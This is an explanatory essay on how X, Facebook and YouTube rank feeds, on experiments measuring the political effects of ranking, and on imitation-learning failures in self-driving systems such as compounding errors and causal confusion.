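In 2023, Twitter's engineers chose hundreds of features by hand, such as whether a post had a picture and how many followers its author had, and a neural network used them to predict reactions. The code also openly favoured paying customers. According to Bekavac and Mayer, it multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. If its author had a checkmark, the pleasant post's score would rise from 0.20 to 0.80 for the author's followers, well above the irritating post's score.

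The repository that X published in January 2026 has a different design. xAI says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" in favour of one transformer, a type of neural network. The model adapts the design of xAI's language model Grok and learns to make predictions from each viewer's history of likes, replies and shares. Engineers used to write a bonus for fresh posts, but helloai notes that the model now learns how to use a post's age.

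Musk promised an update every four weeks, but the next major one came in May.

| Release | What it added | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Hand-made features, explicit boosts, weights in the documentation | The model's trained parameters and its data |
| September 2025 | Labels that Grok attaches to posts | The weights in use, Grok's instructions |
| January 2026 | The single-transformer design | The weights, trained parameters, data |
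| May 2026 | A small trained model that outsiders can run, software that classifies posts, placement of advertisements | The weights, the full model's parameters, data |
| August 2026 | The weights and more of the filters | The full model's parameters, Grok's checks for rule violations |

The claim about hand-engineered features is narrower than it may sound, because people still choose the actions, the weights and the filters. The code lowers the scores of repeated authors, adjusts the scores of posts by strangers and gives no credit for viewing very short videos. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, the developer Mehmet Aras found that the code can also place one specially requested post above everything the model ranked.

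Clubic's *X avertira désormais quand des gouvernements imposent la limitation de publications* describes a filter called Brazil2026ElectionFilter, which X added on 14 August 2026. The filter keeps posts by accounts reported to Brazil's electoral court out of the "For You" feeds of people who don't follow those accounts. The code can prove that this rule, rather than the learned model, is why the posts are missing.

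### What the code leaves out

Bekavac and Mayer tried to find out how much an outsider can learn from the September 2025 release, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to what produced it, checking at each step that the code was still in use. They found 13 places where working code depended on something X had not published. For example, the release listed 30 ranking weights but set them all to zero, and X loads the real values when the system runs. An auditor could therefore see which reactions X predicts but not which ones raise a post's ranking.

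X had left old code in place, and Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references to settings that appear only in code abandoned in 2023. Without the check for unused code, they would have reported gaps in mechanisms that the published system no longer runs.

A visible rule, such as the boost for paying authors, can turn into a hidden one. By 2025 the working code no longer contained the boost multipliers, but the ranking model still received the author's verification status as an input. The model may have learned to raise verified authors' posts, lower them or ignore the status. Reading the code can't show which, but someone with access to the model could find out by scoring the same post with and without the checkmark.

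The 2025 code also contains filters for posts that Grok labels as spam or violent, but it doesn't show how Grok chooses those labels. Another Grok label marks posts as politically left, right or neutral. A programmer commented in the code that this label is only for collecting statistics. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that uses it for ranking, but they couldn't rule out that unpublished services do.

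John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the January 2026 release of X's algorithm "redacted" and complained that it gives a pretence of transparency (Engadget, *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at a media institute in Hamburg, said that earlier versions openly revealed preferences for Musk's posts, whereas bias is now inside the trained model, which has learned that anger keeps people on the platform (Leibniz-HBI, *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*).

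Wiedemann's first claim seems too strong, because helloai describes the mention of Musk in the 2023 code as a tag for collecting statistics, and a tag does not raise a post's score. His second claim is plausible and fits the example of the irritating post. But he was giving an expert opinion and did not have the weights or the model to test it.

The later releases answered some of these complaints. The small model in the May release lets anyone run the whole process, from gathering candidates to ranking them, though it may rank posts differently from the larger model in use. According to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X published the weights in August after letting outside specialists review the code. X withheld the Grok systems that predict rule violations, arguing that spammers would use them to avoid detection, which is a fair reason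 for at least some secrecy.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the August code, counts about sixty predictions, each with its own weight, and finds that a like has a lower weight than any other positive reaction. People clearly chose that preference. But the full model's trained parameters remain unpublished, according to the anonymous notes *What's missing* (2026). Outsiders can see that a reply has more weight than a like, but can't calculate whether a given post has a 1 or a 4 per cent chance of getting a reply. Even with the parameters, researchers would need the training data to explain why the model makes that prediction.

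### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He said passively watching videos and reading articles might be less good for people, and that he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on Facebook.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article, uses internal documents to describe the change. Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a substantial comment 30, and adjusted the points for how close the people involved were. The documents also show a commercial motive that Zuckerberg had not stressed. Comments and other interactions fell during 2017, and employees worried about what that meant for the company.

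Apart from the adjustment for closeness, the formula treated a family's congratulations and a fight between strangers the same way. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that divisive articles were doing unusually well. Facebook's researchers reported that political parties in Europe had changed what they posted. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the new ranking. These are the parties' own accounts, and they had an interest in blaming the ranking for their tone, but a party that paid attention to its results would have had good reason to post more negative content.

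Merrill and Oremus (2021) of the *Washington Post* reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that in 2017 Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes when ranking posts. An employee warned that this could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that it was possible. By 2019 the company's data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists then found less misinformation and less disturbing content in people's feeds, with no drop in activity.

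Facebook told the *Journal* that its ranking was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That may be true, but it does not address whether the ranking rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, an engineering vice-president, answered more directly. He said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to find and reduce the resulting problems.

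Nothing in these reports suggests that Facebook wanted an angrier feed, but it was warned about the emoji weights before the problem appeared. It also knew about the wider effects for some time before it acted on many of them. In 2020, according to the *Journal*, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend one fix for heavily shared posts if doing so would materially reduce the interactions that the formula measured.

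Facebook's ranking still infers people's interests from what they like, comment on and watch, but users can now correct it by typing what they want to see more or less of. According to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), a language model helps to adjust their recommendations in the same session. The viewer of the irritating post could then explain that she answered it because she disliked it, if she took the trouble.

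### YouTube's move from clicks to viewing time

Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that people clicked on, so uploaders could succeed with a misleading title or a suggestive picture. To fix this, YouTube changed its objective to favour videos that kept people watching. A video that 100 people open and leave after ten seconds gets about 17 minutes of viewing, while one that 20 people watch for five minutes each gets 100 minutes.

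Cristos Goodrow, who led the work, recalled in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20 per cent. The company accepted this drop because it thought viewing time was a better sign of value. It also set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016.

Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommendations, told Paul Lewis of the *Guardian* that viewing time was the priority and everything else was considered a distraction. *'Fiction is outperforming reality'* (Lewis, 2018) also describes a program Chaslot wrote to follow YouTube's recommendations from one video to the next. He said they led disproportionately to divisive and conspiratorial videos. Google, YouTube's owner, strongly disagreed with his methods and conclusions, and said that recommendations reflected what people searched for and chose to watch. Chaslot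 had been dismissed in 2013, and his program couldn't show what ordinary users received because it had no viewing history. Google's reply is also weakened by the fact that what people choose to watch depends partly on what YouTube has recommended.

The best evidence that YouTube tolerated the problem is its rejection of a proposal by Yonatan Zunger, then an engineer at Google. He suggested that YouTube stop recommending videos that came close to breaking its rules, but leave them on the site. Mark Bergen reported the rejection in *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant* (Bloomberg, 2019). In January 2019 YouTube announced a very similar policy. It disputed that its leaders had been inattentive, and said that dealing with such videos had been its main focus for the previous two years. Viewing time, like clicks, was only a proxy for what viewers valued, so YouTube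 had also started asking them in surveys whether a video had been worth their time, and had trained a model to predict the answers.

In October 2026 Musk announced that X would also give more weight to viewing time. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes a new ranking model that better predicts how long someone will look at a post, and another new model that searches for candidate posts that people read to the end. X has not disclosed how much these predictions count compared with likes and replies. The change could help a careful explanation that few people bother to like, but Tom's Guide points out that it could equally help an outrageous claim or a long argument. That risk was foreseeable from YouTube's experience.

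## What do experiments show about the effects of feeds?

X's published code shows how the feed scores posts, but not how reading the feed affects people. To measure that, researchers need to know the counterfactual, which is what the same people would have thought or done with a different feed. Nobody can observe this, so experimenters use a stand-in, usually a randomly chosen group of similar people. Experiments on X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have used very different stand-ins, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

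### Seven weeks with X's algorithm on or off

In 2023, X's users could choose between "For You", the ranked feed, and a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks that summer. They worked without X's help, recruited participants through the polling company YouGov and paid them a few dollars to stay on their assigned feed.

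About three quarters of the participants were already using the ranked feed, so the researchers ran two experiments at once, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off.

| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithm | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Put Republican issues first, such as immigration and crime (average score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
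| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right on all three political questions in the table. It did not change which party they identified with or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change any outcome in the table.

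The effects were modest. On an index of all questions about policy and current news, switching the algorithm on shifted opinion by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The rise of about 5.5 points in objections to the Trump investigations equals about 32 of the 580 people who switched. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points, so the true effect could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, although the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

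Several hundred participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the ranked one. Liberal posts rose from 32.0 to 33.0 per cent, and still outnumbered conservative posts by almost two to one in the ranked feed. The sources of posts changed more than their politics, with news organisations' share falling from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent and political activists' share rising from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent. Participants got all these changes together, so the experiment can't show which of them moved people's opinions.

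### Why switching it off did not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the asymmetry. If someone switches to the ranked feed and follows five activists she discovers there, their posts will still appear if she later returns to the chronological feed. People who had used the ranked feed for years had presumably followed such accounts long before the experiment, so those who were switched to the chronological feed kept reading the same activists as those who stayed on the ranked one.

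The data fit this account well. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had not. On several questions, the people who switched it on also ended up close to those who had been using it all along.

The finding that switching off had no effect is fairly solid, because that experiment had three times as many participants as the one on switching on. The opinion index moved by only 0.02 standard deviations, and not in the liberal direction. The confidence interval, calculated from the published p-value, is roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a reversal as large as the 0.12 increase from switching on.

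However, the researchers inferred the lasting effect by comparing different people, because nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again. Users of the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but these users may also have differed in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much control they like to have. A direct test would switch the algorithm on for a random half of these users, switch it off again, and compare the two halves some months later.

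### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known earlier experiment, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), found no effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, the researchers moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months, while a control group kept the usual ranking. About 23,000 users took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works.

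People given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, and they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the uncivil content they saw fell by almost half (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Yet the researchers found no significant change in affective polarization, in how far apart people were on the issues, or in what they knew about politics. The study had enough participants to detect a shift in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations.

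This result conflicts with the one from X less than it seems to. Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off, and switching it off had no political effect on X either. Neither team found an effect on affective polarization. The shift in opinions when people on X switched the algorithm on still needs explaining, but the Meta experiment did not test switching it on.

Other differences may also matter. Politics made up about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected on X, but only a small part of what people saw on Facebook. Opinions about a current criminal case may also change more easily than feelings about a party, especially during a presidential election. According to Iyer, the Meta researchers also suggested that three months may have been too short and that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which could influence what those friends shared.

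That last point limits nearly all of these experiments. If ranking leads politicians to write angrier posts, as one Polish party claimed about Facebook, people with ranked feeds and people with chronological feeds will both read them, so comparing the two groups misses that part of the effect, however many people take part. A feed could therefore have little effect on a user's attitudes compared with those of someone using a different feed, but a larger effect on politics as a whole.

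Critics have also disputed how independent the Meta experiments were. The company was closely involved in choosing the questions and methods, although it said it had no power to restrict the findings. Michael Wagner, the University of Wisconsin professor appointed to observe the project, said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. He also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, which makes it unlikely that anyone suppressed an effect. The choice of questions is a more serious problem, because outsiders can't tell what the experiments would have found if they had addressed different ones.

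Another dispute concerns the control group, whose ranked feed may have been unusually mild because Facebook had already reduced the amount of partisan content in circulation before the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues warn that platforms can change their algorithms during a study without telling the researchers, and they cite a letter to *Science* about the Meta experiment. If that happened, the result describes Facebook's feed under special election measures and is weaker evidence about its feed at other times.

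A chronological feed isn't a neutral standard of comparison either, because it favours people who post often. Someone who posts 40 times a day gets 40 times as many places in it as someone who posts once. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's* similarly notes that a purely chronological Facebook feed doesn't penalise people who post constantly to get attention.

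In one experiment on Facebook, researchers removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. In a related experiment, they cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change had a measurable effect on polarization, which is evidence against the idea that reshares or like-minded sources alone polarize users within a few months.

### What people react to and what they say they want

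Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. Twitter's formula relied mainly on revealed preferences. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested it against stated preferences in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten posts from each person's ranked feed, along with the ten newest posts from accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users about each post, including whether they wanted to see more like it. This let the researchers compare each user's ranked posts with what the same user would have seen in a chronological feed.

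| Measure | Ranked posts compared with chronological posts, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such posts, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts, politics only | −0.18 |

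Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users liked the posts in the ranked feed slightly better overall than those in a chronological feed. However, users said they wanted the political posts that ranking picked less than the chronological ones. Ranking also picked angrier posts, and the difference in their writers' anger rose to 0.75 standard deviations among political posts.

The researchers expected the ranked posts to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms partly on whether users come back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

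Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the roughly 20 posts they had collected. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted to see posts like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want them. The ten highest-scoring posts were less angry and less hostile than Twitter's selection, but most of the improvement came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Suppose a Democrat's 20 posts include three attacks on Democrats and three on Republicans. If she rejects only the attacks on Democrats, she halves the hostility in her feed but keeps all the attacks on Republicans.

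When posts tied on the user's score, putting the less hostile ones first greatly reduced hostility in the feed without adding more posts from the user's own side. The result may not carry over to a real platform, which can choose from far more than 20 posts.

Stated preferences aren't necessarily truer than those people show through their behaviour. A man who reads angry posts every evening but tells a survey that he doesn't want them may regret the habit, or he may be giving the answer he thinks is respectable. The study found that participants' stated preferences differed from Twitter's selection of political posts, but it doesn't show which they would endorse after more thought. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged posts one at a time instead of scrolling past them.

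### Moving only the hostile posts

Switching on a ranked feed changes the mix of entertainment, news, politics and posts from strangers all at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only how hostile political posts were ranked on X. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes.

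The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. After three days with no changes, one group had hostile posts pushed far down their X feeds for a week, and another had extra hostile posts from their own side added to theirs. Each group was compared with a control group whose feeds stayed as X had ranked them.

People then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Pushing hostile posts down raised the rating by 2.11 degrees (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06) compared with the control group, and adding them lowered it by 2.48 (0.17 to 4.79). These intervals are wide, but a fluke is less likely because opposite changes had opposite effects. In surveys placed inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 when hostile posts moved down and rose by about 5 when they moved up. The effects on emotions did not show up in the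 survey after the experiment.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of rising hostility between Americans of different parties. The comparison conveys the size of the change but could give the wrong idea of how long it lasts, because they measured it the day after the experiment ended. They also included only people who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political.

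It is unclear how much hostile content it takes to produce such an effect. The first group had an average of 85 hostile posts a day pushed down, while the second had only 11 added, yet the estimated effects were similar in size. Perhaps a few posts near the top cause most of the effect, but the intervals are so wide that the true effects could also differ a good deal.

The researchers found no significant loss of engagement when they moved hostile posts down the feed, which would make the change more attractive to a platform. However, the reshare rate was 0.46 per cent among users who had the changed feed, against 0.74 per cent in the control group. A drop of more than a third would matter to a company, but the experiment was too small to show whether it was real. An exploratory analysis found that hostile posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts, but that political posts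 attracted more than non-political ones. A ranking formula could therefore promote hostile posts just by promoting political ones.

### YouTube's push and the viewer's choice

People often measure a recommender's influence by counting clicks on its suggestions. This can overstate the influence, as *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) explains with the example of a shopper who looks up winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. If he would have searched for a hat anyway, the recommendation did not cause the visit. Earlier estimates based on such counts attributed roughly 10 to 30 per cent of a site's activity to recommenders, which is probably too high.

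The same problem arises when someone watches one far-right video after another on YouTube. To separate the recommender's push from the viewer's choice, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, took the viewing histories of 125 real people and replayed them with automated accounts:

1. Four accounts watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each.
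2. One account went on to watch that person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three followed fixed rules. One always took the top suggestion beside the video, one picked at random from those suggestions, and one picked at random from the homepage.
4. The researchers compared how partisan the videos were, using a score for each channel.

The researchers compared the average partisan score of the videos a person watched with that of a rule-following account's videos, and treated the difference as the person's own preference. If the person's videos averaged 0.20 and the account's averaged 0.12, for example, the preference would be 0.08. A negative difference would mean that YouTube was pushing towards more partisan videos than the person chose.

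The differences were positive on average. For people who watched mostly centrist news, all four accounts saw similar material. For heavy viewers of far-right channels, the accounts that followed YouTube's suggestions drifted towards the centre while the real histories stayed far to the right. In a second experiment, accounts switched from far-right videos to centrist ones. The suggestions beside the video lost their far-right slant within about 30 videos, but the homepage still offered a few far-right videos after 90.

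The 2023 experiments are better evidence about YouTube's recommendations than Guillaume Chaslot's program, which had no viewing history. They don't refute his claims, because YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 and nobody can now rerun the experiments on the earlier system.

The method also doesn't measure the change in users' tastes that Stuart Russell warned about. An automated account has no tastes to change. The real histories came from people who had been seeing YouTube's recommendations for years, so any effect those recommendations had on their tastes is counted here as their own preference. The experiment shows that the recommendations were, on average, less partisan than what these viewers went on to watch, but it can't show how the viewers came to want those videos.

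### A tilt to the right, and whether anyone meant it

Twitter's own researchers had a comparison that outsiders could not have set up. When the company introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users worldwide on a chronological one. Using this group, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, measured how much ranking increased the reach of posts by 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries:

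amplification = (share of ranked users who saw the posts ÷ share of chronological users who saw them) − 1

If 3 per cent of users with ranked feeds and 2 per cent of users with chronological feeds saw a party's posts, the amplification is 50 per cent. Between April and August 2020, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one in every country studied except Germany, where the difference was not statistically significant. In Canada, amplification was 167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

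The tilt disappeared when the researchers compared individual politicians. A party's reach counts each user once, so one party can gain more than another even when ranking raises every politician's audience equally. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and ranking raises each politician's audience from 100 users to 150. In the first party, the two audiences never overlap, so the party's reach goes from 200 to 300, a gain of 50 per cent. In the second, both politicians used to reach the same 100 people and now reach separate groups, so the party's reach goes from 100 to 300, a gain of 200 per cent.

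Huszár and colleagues did not establish why the right gained more. They mention that parties use Twitter differently, which could lead the same formula to treat them differently. They also warn that the chronological group was never fully isolated from the effects of ranking, since it saw posts shared by users with ranked feeds. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking. They think their figures probably understate the effect.

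Gauthier and colleagues found a tilt in the same direction three years later, after Elon Musk had bought the company. Ranking had also favoured the mainstream right under the previous owners, which weakens the case that Musk, who went on to endorse Trump in 2024, ordered the tilt. His engineers could still have added to it.

Random assignment can show that switching the algorithm on changed people's opinions, but not why the algorithm selects the posts it does. An engineer might have programmed it to boost conservative accounts. Or conservative posts might have attracted more replies that year, so that a formula rewarding replies would promote them without taking politics into account. Either explanation would produce the same feeds and survey answers. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, favours the second. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows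 X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), he says such shifts may be a by-product of competition for attention. The ranked posts in the X experiment had nearly five times as many likes as the chronological ones, which fits his view but doesn't prove it.

Someone with access to the model could test the two explanations by checking whether conservative and liberal posts with the same predicted reactions get the same final score. If they do, the formula itself adds no political bonus, although the predictions could still be biased. Internal documents would be better evidence of what the engineers wanted. They could also show whether the company, even if it hadn't planned the tilt, learned of it and decided to keep it. Twitter's management could have read about the tilt in a 2021 paper by the company's own researchers.

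Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment before X introduced its 2026 ranking model and announced that viewing time would count for more. These changes could have strengthened, weakened or reversed the political effect. Researchers could repeat the experiment without X's permission as long as users can still choose between the two feeds.

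## What does a car learn by mistake when it learns from human drivers?

Researchers who study learned driving know more about why their systems go wrong than outside researchers know about X's ranking model, because they can retrain a system with one input removed and see in a simulator how its driving changes. They have found that a network can predict a driver's next action very accurately and still drive badly. Small errors take it into situations that aren't in the recordings it learned from, and it may have learned to respond to something that accompanies braking or waiting instead of what caused the driver to do so.

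### Separate modules or one network

A modular driving system splits driving into separate tasks. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb, a perception module detects a person 12 metres ahead, a prediction module estimates that she will be in the car's lane in two seconds, and a planning module outputs a command to brake. Engineers can train some of these modules and write others by hand. If the car fails to brake, they can check each module's output to find the error. But a module passes on only the kinds of information its designers thought to include. If the perception module has no way to report that the pedestrian is looking at her phone, the planning module can't allow for it.

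An end-to-end system uses a single network to turn camera images into steering and braking commands. Training adjusts the whole network at once, so it can use cues that nobody specified, but engineers have fewer intermediate outputs to check when it fails.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president for AI, describes the company's Full Self-Driving software as a single end-to-end network that uses only cameras, without radar, detailed maps or lidar, which measures distance with lasers (*Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, 2026). Tesla reported 1.48 million active subscriptions to the software in the second quarter of 2026. Elluswamy has argued that a network trained on human driving picks up human values, such as when to enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, according to Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

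Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that engineers can train end to end, but which also produces readable lists of objects and a map of the road. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate onboard system checks every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. The cars use cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo and Tesla both now train their driving models end to end, so they differ mainly in their sensors, maps and checks.

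Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company had tried purely end-to-end systems and found they did not meet its safety standard at its operating scale. Neither that interview nor Waymo's own post gives figures for the comparison, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour the company because of its head start.

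### How a small error grows

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. The network receives a recorded situation, and training adjusts its parameters to bring its action closer to the driver's. During training, the next situation comes from the recording whatever the network did, but on the road it depends on the network's action. If the network steers slightly too far to the right, the car ends up in a position the human drivers were rarely in, where the network is more likely to make another mistake.

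Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let ε be the network's average error rate in situations from the expert's own driving, and T the number of steps in a drive. If a bad step costs at most 1, then:

extra expected cost ≤ T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound allows a cost of 10, while multiplying the two numbers gives only 0.1. A network could reach the bound if it erred only at the first step, with probability 0.1, which averages 0.001 over the drive. If that error puts the car off the road for good, the cost is 1 at each of the 100 steps, so the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the errors are also permanent but spread evenly over the drive, the expected cost is about 5. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the product to 0.2 but quadruples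 the bound to 40.

The bound is a worst case because it assumes nothing about whether the car can recover. A car that drifts a little on a wide, empty road may incur almost no penalty. Ross and colleagues show that the total penalty grows only in proportion to T if the error rate is measured in situations that the network itself gets into, and if a single wrong action adds no more than a fixed amount u when the expert then takes over. The bound is then uTε, or 0.3 in the example if u is 3. Beside a cliff, u could be as large as T, and the improvement would disappear.

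Their method for meeting the first condition is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat.

Ross and colleagues tested this on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, so a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. More laps of a human's driving did not improve the plain imitator, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. DAgger used about one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never drove off the track. In the game Super Mario Bros., the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it copied always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings never showed how to get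 away from one.

DAgger is harder to use on a public road, because someone would have to let a half-trained car drift towards danger to find out what a human would do there.

### Copying the brake light

More data of the right kind can correct drift, but a network can also learn the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on.

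Training would not catch the mistake, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a camera records ten frames a second, and in an hour the driver brakes 100 times, for three seconds each. The light comes on one frame after the driver presses the pedal and goes out one frame after she releases it. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in only 200 of 36,000 frames, so it is more than 99 per cent accurate, and it will do just as well on new recordings. But when the network drives, only its own braking can switch on the light, so the light stays off and the car never brakes.

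De Haan and colleagues measured the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games, not in a car. They added the expert's previous action to the network's input, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. Networks given this information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra number predicted the expert's moves better on new recordings but scored fewer points when it played.

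The paper also reprints results from another team's driving experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V. The experiment compared two networks that were identical except that only one received the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

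The collision counts varied widely, by 5.7 either way for the first network and 2.6 for the second, so the exact ratio means little. But the pattern is the same as in Pong, and the first network's better score on recordings makes it unlikely that it simply learned less. The experiment doesn't show directly which cue it relied on. The CoinRun program that ran to the right instead of collecting the coin had made a similar mistake, but somebody had to move the coin to expose it, whereas a cloned driver can break the link between cue and cause through its own driving.

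To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, with the rest hidden. They then had it play using different subsets and favoured inputs that went with higher scores. For Pong, they compressed each image into 30 values, which gives more than a billion possible subsets, so they estimated each value's contribution separately. With this method, the network played Pong as well as one that had never seen the extra number. They also tried asking an expert which actions were right, instead of using game scores, but this did not work on the Atari games. The method needs inputs that separate causes from other things, and they had tested it only in fairly simple settings.

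Later researchers looked for less demanding remedies. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on networks that repeat their previous action, and its training method needs no trial runs. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues varied the starting state to work out which inputs to hide, but they applied this to only two small control tasks.

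### Cars that stop and do not start again

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports causal confusion in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. A network was trained to copy a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. The network itself received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "take the next right". It then had to reach a destination in time without a collision, in varying amounts of traffic.

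Some cars stopped, for example at a red light, and never moved again. Suppose a driver waits at the light for 30 seconds, recorded at ten frames a second. The rule "if the speed is zero, don't accelerate" is right in 299 of those 300 frames and wrong only in the one where the driver sets off. Removing the speed input isn't an easy fix, because the network needs it to decide whether to speed up or slow down.

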